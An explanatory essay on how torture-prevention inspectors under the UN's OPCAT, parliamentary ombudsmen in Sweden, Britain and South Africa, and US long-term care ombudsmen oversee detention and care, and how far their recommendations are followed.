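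A complaint also comes after the harm. In a draft treaty circulated by the United Nations (1991), Costa Rica noted that the existing procedures were open only to people who were already victims. The draft took up a 1976 proposal by Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker, for regular visits to places of detention. The UN General Assembly adopted the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT) in December 2002, and it took effect in 2006.

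### Who inspects, and with what powers

The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* sets up two kinds of inspector. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has 25 independent experts who travel to the countries that have joined. Each country must have a national preventive mechanism, which can visit far more often.

Both may enter any place under the state's control where people are or may be deprived of their liberty. They choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and they can talk to detainees without guards present. They can also ask how many people the state is holding, where, and how it treats them. No official may punish anyone for giving them information, whether it is true or false. In Hungary, that would protect a detainee from a slander charge over what he told an inspector, but not from one over a formal complaint to the police.

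Inspectors can only recommend changes. The authorities must consider the recommendations and discuss them, but need not carry them out.

The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) lists 96 states parties to the treaty and 79 designated mechanisms. A state has a year after joining to set one up, so a few of the states without one are still within the deadline. Others missed it long ago, such as Liberia, which ratified the treaty in 2004 and whose mechanism is still "under consideration". Designation does not guarantee independence. Cambodia's mechanism is listed as an "inter-governmental committee", which suggests that it is part of the government it is supposed to check. In the United Kingdom, 21 bodies share the work, coordinated by the prison inspectorate.

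### A visit to Sri Lanka

In November 2025 the Subcommittee announced that it would visit Sri Lanka the following year. A government therefore learns in advance that inspectors are coming, but not which police stations they will enter. A delegation of four met two ministers on 15 June 2026 and stayed until 24 June, according to Daily FT's *UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture concludes second visit to Sri Lanka* (2026).

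After such meetings, a delegation chooses its sites and arrives unannounced. At a police station, the inspectors might first ask for the custody register, before anyone can alter it, and compare it with the people in the cells. A detainee missing from the register is already a finding. The inspectors then choose people to interview. Petersen, a doctor and former vice-chair of the Subcommittee, warns that the prisoners who are easiest to reach may be bosses among the inmates, who sometimes share bribes with the staff and have their own reasons to hide what goes on. Interviewing many prisoners reduces the risk of relying on these bosses and makes it harder for guards to work out who said what.

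The delegation later sends the government a confidential report. The government has six months to respond, according to *Tackling torture* by MDAC, a disability rights group. The government also decides whether the public may read the report.

Tamil Guardian's *UN torture prevention body returns to Sri Lanka amid continued concerns* reports that the delegation came in 2026 to check whether the authorities had carried out recommendations from 2019. Human rights organisations were still alleging widespread torture. Seven years is too long to leave a police station unchecked, so the system depends on national inspectors going back in the meantime.

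### Refused entry

In October 2022 the Subcommittee went to Australia, which had ratified the treaty five years earlier. New South Wales would not let the delegation into any of its places of detention, and Queensland kept it out of mental health wards. The federal government cooperated, but the treaty applies to every part of a federal country, so one state's refusal puts the whole country in breach. The Subcommittee suspended the visit after about a week. In February 2023, still without a promise of full access, it ended the visit. It had done this only once before, in Rwanda, where it also feared reprisals against people it interviewed.

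The refusal did not show that New South Wales was mistreating prisoners, and the state had its own prison inspector. But if an inspector accepts a partial tour, the government decides which places are inspected. By leaving, the Subcommittee made the obstruction public, which was almost the only sanction it had. If a state refuses to cooperate, the Subcommittee's parent body, the Committee against Torture, may issue a public statement, but neither body can force a state to grant access. Australia has since made some progress, and the Subcommittee counts it among five countries that gained a national mechanism in 2025.

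A state can also leave an inspection system, as Russia did when it withdrew from the separate European convention against torture. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee says that no independent outside body can now monitor detention in Russia.

### Visits the UN could not afford

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture made eight visits in 2023, according to Capital Ethiopia (2024). It planned eight for 2025 but made only four, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, because the UN was short of cash. UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026) adds that these four delegations still visited more than 100 places of detention and interviewed more than 900 people.

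The Subcommittee planned six visits for 2026, three of them postponed from 2025, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* (2025). By the end of June, delegations had been to Mexico, France and Sri Lanka. The Subcommittee had paid for the Mexican visit out of savings. France had waited for its first visit since joining the treaty in 2008, according to Scoop's *France* (2026). OMCT, an anti-torture network, reported that the shortage of money also affected the Committee against Torture, which in May could not confirm the dates of its next session.

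At the 2025 rate, the Subcommittee would need 24 years to visit every member country once, and at eight visits a year it would still need 12. The European committee covers fewer than half as many countries and made 22 visits in 2025, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe’s Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)*. An officer in a country that expects one UN delegation every decade or two has little reason to fear being caught by it. Petersen thinks the mere presence of inspectors normally deters torture only if they come very often.

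### Does inspection reduce torture?

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley led the most ambitious study of whether torture prevention works. Their book *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) covers 16 countries from 1985 to 2014, including Norway, Turkey, Ethiopia and India. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) commissioned the research, as its *Yes, Torture Prevention Works* acknowledges, and APT has an obvious interest in the answer.

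Carver and Handley gave each country a score for each year, based on human rights reports, official statistics and interviews. They awarded 0 to 3 points for how often torture occurred, one more if it occurred throughout the country, and another if its methods were especially severe. Counting reported cases would have been misleading, because victims and journalists can speak more freely in open countries. In one existing index, torture appeared much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia.

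They scored preventive measures from 0 to 2 by how well the measures met international standards, and kept the law separate from what officials did. The measures fell into four groups: safeguards in detention, prosecution of torturers, monitoring by inspectors, and handling of complaints.

Detention practice had by far the strongest link with less torture. This practice includes telling the family where a suspect is, letting him see a lawyer and a doctor, recording interrogations, and bringing him promptly before a judge. Prosecution practice came next, followed by monitoring practice. Only detention practice kept a nearly consistent, statistically significant link after adjusting for democracy, conflict, national income and population. Laws mattered less than practice in almost every case.

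Complaints bodies performed worst in Carver and Handley's comparison. In a post on the International Law Observer, they wrote that these bodies had no detectable preventive effect, though such bodies may still provide a remedy for individuals. This is consistent with the case for inspecting places of detention without waiting for a complaint, but it doesn't show that inspectors are much better at preventing harm.

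The study's main weakness as evidence on OPCAT is that only two of the 16 countries had a working national mechanism, and only for part of the period. Most of its evidence on monitoring comes from other kinds of inspector. The torture score is also crude. Petersen points out that a country where severe torture is rare but occurs everywhere gets 3 points, the same as a country where half the police stations routinely use milder methods. He suspects that some of Turkey's improvement was a switch to methods that are easier to conceal. Carver and Handley reply that they never treated torture as less severe because it left no marks.

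Petersen disagrees with Carver and Handley mainly about how monitoring works. If inspectors persuade a police force to let suspects call a lawyer, and beatings then become less common, a statistical comparison may attribute the decline to the lawyers and find little separate effect from the inspections. Petersen notes that monitoring improved more than any other group of measures while torture was falling. Carver and Handley accept that inspectors can bring about safeguards, but argue that the safeguards account for most of the reduction in torture and that a government can adopt them without inspectors, as Britain did.

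Both views are consistent with the figures, which show correlations. A government that wants to end torture may introduce safeguards and inspectors together, and its determination may matter more than either. The best evidence for frequent visits comes from Georgia, where monitors visited police stations in some areas every week in the mid-2000s and torture there fell sharply. But Georgia was also educating officials and campaigning for an anti-torture law at the time, so weekly visits may not work as well elsewhere.

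Chang's *Another Empty Promise?* (2018) used later data to study which states joined OPCAT and whether they complied, rather than its effect on torture. Chang found that governments with the worst records were not deterred from joining, as they should have been if they expected inspection to be burdensome. About a third of members had not set up a national mechanism, though that number appears to have fallen to 17 of 96 states, according to APT's current figures. About half had neither asked for publication of the Subcommittee's reports on them nor replied to those reports. Most members let the Subcommittee in without obstruction, but a government can easily do that if the visit is rare and the report stays secret.

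### A certificate of good conduct

Inspection can do harm if it makes a bad institution look respectable. In June 1944 the SS let Maurice Rossel, a Red Cross delegate, and two Danish officials tour Theresienstadt, a ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia. The SS had first sent about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz to make the place look less crowded, and had made others plant gardens and paint houses. The visitors followed a prepared route with SS escorts. Rossel wrote a favourable report, and that autumn the SS deported thousands more people to Auschwitz.

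Petersen has a similar concern about ordinary safeguards. He writes that in Spain, lawyers for terrorism suspects in custody could not speak to their clients or even see them, and merely witnessed their statements to the police. The authorities could still claim that every suspect had a lawyer. He concludes that such measures may lend legitimacy to a bad system and, at worst, be counterproductive.

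Carver and Handley reply that their scoring already accounts for this, because a medical examination that is always compromised scores zero, the same as no examination. That resolves the statistical problem, but a sham examination can be worse than none if a court later accepts it as proof that nothing happened.

OPCAT's rules address this better, because inspectors who arrive unannounced, choose their own route and talk to prisoners alone are much harder to deceive than Rossel was. They can also leave, as the Subcommittee did in Australia, and so deny the government their endorsement. A government that knows the dates of a UN visit may still move prisoners or warn them to keep quiet. National inspectors are harder to prepare for because they could come in any week of the year.

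Secrecy is a more serious weakness. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had sent governments 95 reports, of which 58 were public. In the other 37 cases, some of them recent, a government could advertise the visit without revealing what the inspectors found. Confidentiality may persuade a reluctant government to open its prisons, but some states accept inspections without it. In 2025 San Marino became the eighteenth state to agree to automatic publication of the European committee's reports, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed early in 2026. UN inspections would be much harder to misuse if the parties to OPCAT also agreed to automatic publication.

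Even a truthful public report covers only the places that inspectors examined. In October 2026 Rwanda's National Commission for Human Rights, which is also the country's preventive mechanism, told parliament that detention facilities had made progress on its recommendations, though problems remained. The commission drew on research covering 13 prisons and 26 cells used in criminal investigations, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Four months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Two More Journalists Arrested in Rwanda* (2026) had reported that two journalists were facing charges for their coverage of the Kigali Transit Center, an unofficial facility where the authorities hold people they consider "undesirable". Conditions in the prisons may well have improved, but that doesn't help people whom the police take elsewhere. In Carver and Handley's study, no single measure was more strongly linked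 to low levels of torture than the absence of unofficial detention.

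## Parliamentary ombudsmen and recommendations nobody must obey

Most ombudsmen, like OPCAT's inspectors, can only make recommendations. Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen have also served as the country's preventive mechanism under OPCAT since 2011. Officials follow ombudsmen's recommendations in most cases even though they don't have to, and the exceptions help explain why.

### From prosecutor to critic

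The earliest ombudsmen could prosecute officials as well as make recommendations. In 1713 King Charles XII of Sweden was in Turkey and had been abroad for almost 13 years, while his administration at home fell into disarray. He created a Supreme Ombudsman (the word is Swedish for "representative") to watch over judges and officials on his behalf and prosecute those who neglected their duties. After Sweden deposed a later king in 1809, a new constitution gave parliament its own ombudsman, independent of the government. According to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, he was also a prosecutor, and at first he either dropped a case or took the official to court.

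The ombudsmen began to let minor offenders off with a reprimand, and parliament formally recognised this practice in 1915. They also came to criticise officials who had committed no punishable offence. Today they mostly advise and criticise, but they can still prosecute an official for a crime committed in office.

Finland copied the institution in 1919 and Denmark in 1955, as nordics.info recounts. The Danish ombudsman can criticise, recommend and state an opinion, but cannot prosecute. The first Danish ombudsman, the law professor Stephan Hurwitz, promoted the office abroad, and in the 1960s New Zealand, Norway and Britain set up similar ones. The Danish version was easier to adopt because it took no decisions away from courts or ministers. It is also a better test of whether criticism works by itself, since Swedish officials may comply because their ombudsman can prosecute them.

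### How a complaint becomes a recommendation

A prisoner in Sweden who believes that staff are keeping him in isolation without the reviews the law requires can write to the ombudsmen, saying which prison it is, what happened and when. *The Act with Instruction for the Parliamentary Ombudsmen* (Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen, 2023) bars the prison from blocking this letter, even if the prison restricts his other mail. The act does not require the person complaining to be the person affected, so his sister or another prisoner could complain instead, without the arguments over standing that next friends face in American courts.

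The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen investigate few of the complaints they receive. Their *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records nearly 12,000 complaints in 2024 and about 400 decisions in investigated cases, or roughly one for every 30 complaints. Those odds are much better than for a letter to India's Supreme Court, but still poor for a prisoner with nobody else to turn to. Heads of division and legal staff, rather than the ombudsmen, made about 57% of the decisions to dismiss. About 2,500 of the complaints concerned prisons and probation, a field in which Sweden has no ordinary supervisory body. Erik Nymansson, the chief ombudsman, warns that his office cannot take the place of one.

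If the office does investigate, the prison must open its files and explain itself, and an ombudsman can impose a fine of up to 10,000 kronor on anyone who withholds information. The ombudsman then decides whether the isolation was unlawful or otherwise wrong, but cannot order the prison to end it. The ombudsman may ask parliament or the government to change the law. The ombudsmen report every year to parliament, whose constitutional committee may examine their documents.

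Other countries give the official more chances to answer. Denmark's ombudsman must hear from an authority before criticising it. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman shows both sides a draft, recommends a remedy in the final report and can tell Parliament if a department refuses to provide it. Sharing a draft lets people correct mistakes before publication and makes it harder for officials to complain later that nobody listened to them. It also takes time, and a man in an isolation cell needs an answer quickly. One British investigation, into changes to women's pensions, began in 2018 and ended in 2024.

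### Why officials usually comply

A prison governor can dismiss a prisoner's story more easily than an account that an independent lawyer has compiled from the prison's own records. Publicity adds to the pressure. Nymansson reports that media coverage of his office's decisions grew by just over 20% in 2023 and another 8% in 2024, and his staff try to work to journalists' deadlines. In England, a council that rejects the local government ombudsman's recommendations may have to pay to publish a statement about it in a local newspaper.

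Members of parliament can also ask a minister why his department ignored a report, and he will usually need better reasons than the official first gave. An agency that attracts thousands of complaints a year will also have to deal with the ombudsman again, so it has good reason to stay on reasonable terms. Most remedies are inexpensive, and providing an apology, a fresh decision or a few hundred pounds may cost a department less than arguing about whether it should.

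Offices that publish compliance rates tend to report high ones, but they count different things. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman has reported rates above 99% in recent years. It counts a case as compliant when it is satisfied that the council or care provider has carried out the agreed remedy. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the institutions of the European Union, has typically reported about 80%. That figure counts favourable replies to the office's proposals, even if the institution has only promised to act. The proposals include suggestions for improvement in cases where the office found no maladministration (bad or careless administration).

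The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that English councils are more willing to follow recommendations than European officials. An ombudsman can also raise its rate by asking for less. Neither rate covers people who never complained or whose complaints the ombudsman never took up.

### When a minister may reject a finding

The British courts have had to decide how freely a minister may disagree with an ombudsman. Between 1996 and 2004 the Department for Work and Pensions published leaflets encouraging people to stay in company pension schemes. According to Landmark Chambers' *Bradley v Secretary of State for Pensions*, the ombudsman's report of March 2006 found the leaflets misleading because they did not warn readers that their pensions were at risk if a scheme closed. The minister rejected the report, and four pensioners who had lost most of their pensions took him to court.

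In *R (Bradley) v Work and Pensions Secretary* (2008), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument by the ombudsman's lawyers that a minister must accept findings of maladministration and injustice unless a court overturns them, as notes from Oxford University Press explain. But WLR Daily's *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008) adds that a minister needs a good reason for rejecting a finding of maladministration itself, and that merely preferring another rational view is not enough. In a later case about the insurer Equitable Life, a court called for "cogent" reasons and decided that some of the government's fell short, according to the legal website InsureReinsure.

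If an ombudsman reads a file and finds that an official misled a widow about her benefits, the minister could reply that the ombudsman overlooked a letter in which the official corrected the mistake. It would not be enough to say that a sensible person might have believed the official.

A minister who accepts the ombudsman's findings can still reject a recommendation to pay, but must justify the refusal "in the parliamentary arena", in the court's words. This division is sensible because the ombudsman has studied the facts and Parliament controls public money, but it leaves the remedy to politics. The political outcome was fairly good for the pensioners in *Bradley*. In December 2007, before the Court of Appeal had ruled, the government agreed to raise its help to 90% of the core pension they had expected.

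### The women's state pension age

The political process has so far failed a much larger group. A 1995 law raised British women's state pension age from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010, but the department did not start writing to the women individually until 2009. The ombudsman found that two failures between 2005 and 2007 had delayed the letters by 28 months, according to *Government's new decision* (UK Government, 2026). The six women whose complaints the ombudsman examined had not lost money as a direct result, but they had lost chances to plan and some sense of control over their finances. The final report, of 21 March 2024, proposed £1,000 to £2,950 for each of the six and a remedy for other women who had suffered injustice.

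In December 2024 the government accepted there had been maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay compensation. The following month 105 MPs voted to bring in a compensation bill, which did not become law. The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) challenged the refusal in court in March 2025. During the case it emerged that officials had not shown the minister a 2007 study of how many people read pension letters. On 11 November the government promised to decide again whether to pay. On 2 December, a week before the hearing, WASPI agreed to pause its case in return for a decision within about 12 weeks, as the pensioners' organisation NPC (2025) reported.

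The government made its new decision on 29 January 2026 and refused again. In his statement to Parliament, *Government response to Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman’s (PHSO) Investigation*, work and pensions secretary McFadden said that most of the women would not have read and remembered an earlier letter and that the vast majority already knew the pension age was rising. A flat payment to everyone would cost up to £10.3 billion, and most of it would go to women who had known about the change. Paying only those who had suffered would mean checking what millions of people knew 20 years ago.

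In the study that officials had overlooked, 59% of women in their fifties and 30% of people in their forties had read at least part of an unsolicited pension forecast. This helped the government's case, because it took the midpoint, about 45%, as a rough guide to how many of the women would have read a letter about their pension age. Some of that 45% already knew their pension age, but the figure supports compensating fewer women more than it supports compensating none. A letter saying that they would have to wait years longer for their pension might also have attracted more attention than a forecast of how much it would be. The government's practical objection is stronger, because nobody has proposed a cheap way to identify the women who lost out.

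The ombudsman treated the loss of control over one's life as an injustice in itself, even for a woman who could not have changed her plans. WASPI also argues, in *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026), that the government ignored this and asked only whether a letter would have changed what women did. If the judges agree, the government may have to reconsider, but the judges cannot order it to pay.

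Paula Sussex, the current ombudsman, wrote to a parliamentary committee in February that her office could not compel the government and that it was for Parliament to decide whether ministers had done enough. She called such refusals rare (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, 2026). But when an MP asked for a vote on compensation, a minister's reply of 2 March did not offer one (Parallel Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026).

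By May WASPI had gone back to court, and in mid-August it was still waiting for permission to proceed. The department expected to spend about £120,000 plus tax defending the new case (UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026)). Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, and his chancellor had both supported the women before taking office. Neither had shown any sign of doing so in government by 21 October, according to Betteley's *MP calls for budget to find cash for 1950s women* (2026).

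These women can act for themselves. They vote, have a national organisation, and gave £289,568 towards the lawsuit that won them a second decision. Care home residents with dementia who received the same report and the same refusal would probably not have won a second decision.

### When the official has to go to court

South Africa's constitution gives its ombudsman, the Public Protector, the power to "take appropriate remedial action". In March 2014 Thuli Madonsela, who then held the post, reported on public spending at President Jacob Zuma's private home in Nkandla. The works, supposedly for security, included a swimming pool, an amphitheatre, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run. Madonsela told Zuma to repay a reasonable part of the cost of the works unrelated to security. The police minister then issued a report clearing him, and the National Assembly, where Zuma's party had a majority,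 decided that he owed nothing.

Two opposition parties took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously against Zuma and the Assembly on 31 March 2016. Chief Justice Mogoeng Mogoeng held that the Public Protector's remedial action was binding unless a court set it aside. Officials who disagreed with her report could ask a court to review it, but could not ignore it or use a rival inquiry to overrule it. That September Zuma repaid about 7.8 million rand.

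Since the ruling, a South African official who wants to escape a binding remedy must find the money and start a case. In Britain that burden falls on the citizen who thinks the government has wrongly rejected an ombudsman's finding. The South African arrangement is a large advantage for wards, who may have nobody willing to sue for them.

But an ombudsman can also give bad orders. In 2017 Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, instructed a parliamentary committee to begin changing the central bank's constitutional mandate, a change that had little to do with the complaint she was investigating. Parliament could have ignored a recommendation, but a court had to set this instruction aside, which it did within months. Parliament removed her from office in 2023.

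Officials who face a binding order are also more likely to hire lawyers, contest each document and demand a formal hearing, and the ombudsman's procedure may become as slow and expensive as the courts it was meant to spare people. There is a democratic objection to letting an unelected investigator commit £10.3 billion of public money. That objection is much weaker when the remedy costs little and delay does lasting harm, as with a prisoner in isolation or a disabled man whose council has stopped his care. In such cases it would make sense for the remedy to bind unless the official goes to court within a few weeks. For very large sums, a guaranteed vote in parliament would be better.

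International standards oblige officials to answer an ombudsman's recommendations, but not to follow them. In 2019 the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, adopted 25 rules for ombudsmen known as the Venice Principles. Under these rules, parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a large majority, complaining should be free, and the ombudsman should have unrestricted access to documents and a legally enforceable right to a reply within a reasonable time. Like the standards for national human rights institutions, the rules also protect the office from the people it criticises.

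When an official responds badly to an ombudsman's report, the outcome depends on whether somebody with power over that official cares about the report. A prison governor's superiors may want to avoid questions in parliament. A minister answers mainly to a parliament that his own party may control, which is why Zuma could ignore Madonsela for two years. Swedish ombudsmen leave the supervision of ministers to parliament. Ombudsmen who visit nursing homes may find the public more receptive, since many voters have a parent in one, while prisoners have fewer sympathisers. An ombudsman can probably get a prison to correct a guard's mistake, but has much less chance of changing harsh treatment that the minister ordered and most voters support.

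## Long-term care ombudsmen in nursing homes

Long-term care ombudsmen in United States nursing homes take the resident's side from the start. A Swedish ombudsman, by contrast, examines a prisoner's complaint and the prison's answer before taking a view.

The programme grew out of doubts about inspection. In 1971, after widespread reports of abuse in nursing homes, President Richard Nixon proposed that states employ investigators who would focus on residents and make up for the limits of regulation. The next year the federal government paid Idaho, Michigan, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Wisconsin to try the idea. The Institute of Medicine's *Real People Real Problems* (1995), the best-known evaluation of the programme, quotes a 1975 statement by Arthur Flemming, then the federal Commissioner on Aging: "The individual in the nursing home is powerless." Flemming argued that laws do nothing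 for her if nobody applies them to her.

Congress wrote the programme into the Older Americans Act in 1978 and required every state to have one. In 1987 it strengthened ombudsmen's right to enter homes and see records, and in 2006 it extended the programme to assisted living, where residents usually need less nursing. The federal government did not issue detailed rules until 2015. It revised them in 2024 and gave states until October 2025 to comply. ADvancing States' *State Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program* (2025), a guide for the state agencies responsible for the programme, describes the changes as minor. They clarify the ombudsman's independence and require written agreements with legal aid providers and with the officials who license homes.

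### An advocate who needs permission

Some nursing home owners have argued that ombudsmen should be neutral, like the original Scandinavian ombudsmen, but the Institute of Medicine called this a misconception. Campaign groups ran many of the early local programmes, and many volunteers joined because a home had treated a friend or relative badly.

An ombudsman who receives a complaint first talks to the resident in private, asks what she wants, and gets her consent to investigate. He tries to solve the problem to her satisfaction and doesn't have to prove that the home broke a rule. GAO's *Long-Term Care* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, confirms that he cannot take official action against a home. He can't fine it, for example, but with the resident's consent he can refer the case to officials who may be able to.

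State laws require many professionals to report suspected abuse, but federal law overrides this duty for ombudsmen when a report would identify a resident who has not consented to it. The Administration for Community Living's *Long-Term Care Ombudsman FAQ* explains that Congress wanted residents to have somewhere safe to take their concerns. A resident who is afraid of the staff may tell an ombudsman things she would not tell an inspector.

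This rule can put other residents at risk. If a night aide hits her and she refuses to let anyone report it, the aide will be back on the same corridor tomorrow. The ombudsman can visit at night and ask other residents how staff treat them, but those residents may be just as frightened or have dementia. The rule is defensible for a resident who understands the risk, since it is her safety and her home, but it is harder to justify when her neighbours are also at risk.

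### An eviction

Discharge or eviction was the most common nursing home complaint in fiscal 2024, according to the National Long-Term Care Ombudsman Resource Center's *The Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program* (2026). Suppose a home tells an 84-year-old woman to leave because it can no longer meet her needs. She suspects the real reason is that her savings have run out and Medicaid, the public programme that will now pay for her care, pays the home less than she did. Federal rules normally entitle her to 30 days' written notice, with a reason and instructions on how to appeal.

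A nursing home tells a resident that she must leave because it cannot meet her needs. The home must let the ombudsman see her immediately. She tells him that she wants to stay and agrees to let him read her records. He then asks the manager which needs the home cannot meet, and whether a change to her care plan would solve the problem. If the manager still wants her to leave, the ombudsman can, with her consent, refer the case to the state agency that licenses the home.

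A resident who receives a discharge notice can appeal at an administrative hearing, and the home generally has to keep her until there is a decision. The ombudsman can explain the notice, testify, sit with her or speak for her. If she needs a lawyer, the ombudsman will usually send her to a legal aid office, whereas the disability agencies have their own lawyers and can sue.

All this depends on the home giving notice. GAO's count under the same heading includes residents whom homes moved without notice or due process. If a home sends a confused resident to the hospital and refuses to take him back, he may lose his bed before anyone tells the ombudsman.

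### When the guardian is the problem

A resident who has a guardian can still instruct an ombudsman if she understands what she is agreeing to. If she wants a different guardian, the ombudsman can put her in touch with a lawyer or, with her consent, give information to the court that supervises the guardianship.

If a resident cannot express consent and has no legal representative, the U.S. Code requires the ombudsman to look for evidence of what she would have wanted. Without evidence to the contrary, he must assume that she wants her health, safety, welfare and rights protected.

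If a resident has a representative, the ombudsman normally asks that person for consent. Suppose an 84-year-old resident has severe dementia, and her son, who is her guardian, has agreed to move her to a cheaper and worse home. The ombudsman may investigate, because the son made the decision with a care provider and it may harm her. To give her name to regulators, protective services or the police without the son's consent, the ombudsman needs reasonable cause to believe that the son's decision may harm her, as well as approval from the State Ombudsman, who heads the state's programme.

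The State Ombudsman cannot delegate this decision, except to whoever is standing in for her, because the Administration for Community Living considers that these cases can be complex and controversial. The requirement protects families from a volunteer who misreads a quarrel, but it may delay help for a woman due to move on Friday. Only a court can remove the son. The ombudsman's main contribution is to notice the problem, which is valuable because courts rarely send anyone to visit people under guardianship.

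### What the 72% means

In the year to September 2024, ombudsmen handled 205,322 complaints and resolved or partly resolved 72% of them to the satisfaction of the resident or complainant, according to Consumer Voice's *The Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program*. The rate had been 71% in each of the two previous years.

This figure doesn't show how many problems would have gone unsolved without an ombudsman, so it can't be read as the programme's success rate. A daughter might have persuaded the home to replace her mother's lost hearing aid anyway. The figure also combines complaints about cold food with complaints about assault, and full solutions with partial ones. The complainant may be satisfied when the resident is not, and residents with low expectations may be satisfied with little.

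The programmes themselves record the results of complaints. According to the Administration for Community Living's *Supporting Statement for the State Annual Long Term Care Ombudsman Report*, the ombudsman should record a complaint as withdrawn if the resident dies before there is an outcome and has no representative who can say whether the problem was resolved.

The number of complaints is also hard to interpret. In fiscal 2022 it ranged from about 10 per 1,000 beds in one state to 205 in another. The homes in the second state are unlikely to be 20 times worse, and federal officials treat a high number as a sign that residents can reach an ombudsman.

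There are no national figures for fiscal 2025 yet, but some states have published theirs. Complaints in Wisconsin rose 18% to 3,431, according to the Wisconsin Board on Aging and Long Term Care's *Wisconsin Long Term Care Ombudsman Program Annual Report FFY 2025*. This could mean worse care, easier access to ombudsmen or both. The Massachusetts Office of the State Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program's *Annual Report Summary* reports that residents brought 74% of the 2,387 cases the programme closed, and their representatives, friends or relatives brought 20%. The programme itself started only 3%. A resident with severe dementia and no visitors depends on the programme to start a case, which suggests that the people least able to complain are also the least likely to appear in the figures.

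### Fewer volunteers

In 2024 the programme had 2,044 staff and 3,598 trained volunteers. In 2022 it was responsible for more than 3 million residents in about 76,000 homes and spent about $140 million, less than $50 per resident. Officials in one state told GAO that some of their ombudsmen earned $13 to $14 an hour.

Volunteers gave more than 600,000 hours in 2016 and fewer than 300,000 in 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Most of the fall came after 2019. GAO reports about 514,000 hours for that year and 231,000 for 2022. Officials say the number of volunteers had been falling for a decade, as had volunteering in general. Minnesota had only 29 volunteers helping residents in fiscal 2025, according to the state's Office of Ombudsman for Long-Term Care.

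The Congressional Research Service's *Older Americans Act* (2009) reports more than 282,000 complaints for fiscal 2007, so an AARP article is wrong to say that complaints reached a record high in 2024. The programme had 12,600 volunteers in fiscal 2007. That volunteer count may include helpers whom today's count leaves out, but having fewer volunteers could be one reason why ombudsmen now hear fewer complaints.

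Paid staffing has improved since the 1990s, when the Institute of Medicine found one full-time paid ombudsman for every 2,698 beds and recommended one for every 2,000. By 2022 there was one for every 2,193, although some of these staff also helped people living in their own homes. Paid staff are better at complicated cases such as evictions, but volunteers can do more of the regular visiting, which is how ombudsmen meet residents who would never call.

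Federal law sets no minimum number of ombudsman visits. In fiscal 2022, ombudsmen made routine visits every quarter to 47% of nursing homes but only 19% of assisted living and similar homes. Nearly half of the assisted living and similar homes had no visit of any kind that year.

### Shut out in 2020

In March 2020 the federal government told nursing homes to keep out almost all visitors because of Covid-19. Ombudsmen could generally enter only in exceptional cases, such as when a resident was dying. Otherwise the homes had to put residents in touch with an ombudsman by telephone or other means. Relatives had to stay away too, so residents lost both of their main links to the outside at once. New guidance in September let ombudsmen back in, with some exceptions.

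The virus was killing residents in large numbers, and visitors could bring it in. But a telephone call is a poor substitute for a visit. A resident who cannot dial needs a staff member to do it for her, and she may want to complain about that same person. An ombudsman on the telephone also cannot smell urine in a corridor or notice that a resident has lost weight.

Complaints and routine visits both fell during the first year of the pandemic, though some of the people GAO interviewed said that care had got worse. Anyone judging the homes by complaints alone would have concluded that care had improved. Too much changed at once to tell how much harm the absence of ombudsmen did, but the pandemic does show that the complaint system depends on someone visiting in person. By 2022 visits had only partly recovered, and the number of volunteers was still falling.

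In another epidemic, governments could let ombudsmen into nursing homes on the same terms as nurses, with tests and protective equipment. A few trained visitors would add little to the infection risk from staff, who go home every night.

### Do ombudsmen improve care?

The Institute of Medicine cited earlier research that identified regular visits from outsiders as important for the quality of care. *Effectiveness of the State Long-Term Care Ombudsman Programs* explains that the Institute struggled to evaluate the ombudsmen themselves because states did not collect the same data. The Institute also concluded that the programme had too few staff and too little money for its duties.

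Later evaluations relied heavily on opinion. Estes and Zulman's *Effectiveness of the State Long Term Care Ombudsman Programs* used a survey in which the state programmes assessed their own effectiveness. In 2011 the government hired a research institute to design a more rigorous study. The resulting *Evaluation of Five State Long-Term Care Ombudsman Programs*, which NORC at the University of Chicago ran from 2017 to 2022, used interviews and focus groups with residents, relatives, staff and others. Most described good experiences, though they also said that too few people knew about the programme. People who had dealt with an ombudsman could judge whether he was helpful, but they could not tell researchers whether residents are safer in homes that ombudsmen visit often.

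Comparing homes that get many visits with homes that get few would be a better test, but it would face the same selection problem as the studies of CASA volunteers, since ombudsmen may go most often to the worst homes. Ombudsmen also help residents report violations, so a home's official record might get worse while its care improved. Assigning extra visits by lottery would address the selection problem, and researchers could avoid the reporting problem by measuring outcomes that don't depend on complaints, such as bedsores and weight loss. Because so many homes go unvisited, such a trial would not have to take visits away from any home.

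### Ombudsmen inside the state government

Most State Ombudsmen work for the government they are supposed to criticise. GAO counted 31 in the state's agency on ageing, ten in another department, three in an independent state agency and eight in non-profit organisations. An ombudsman may want to say publicly that the state pays homes too little to hire enough nurses, or that its inspectors ignore evictions. But the official who sets those payments or manages those inspectors may be the ombudsman's colleague or boss.

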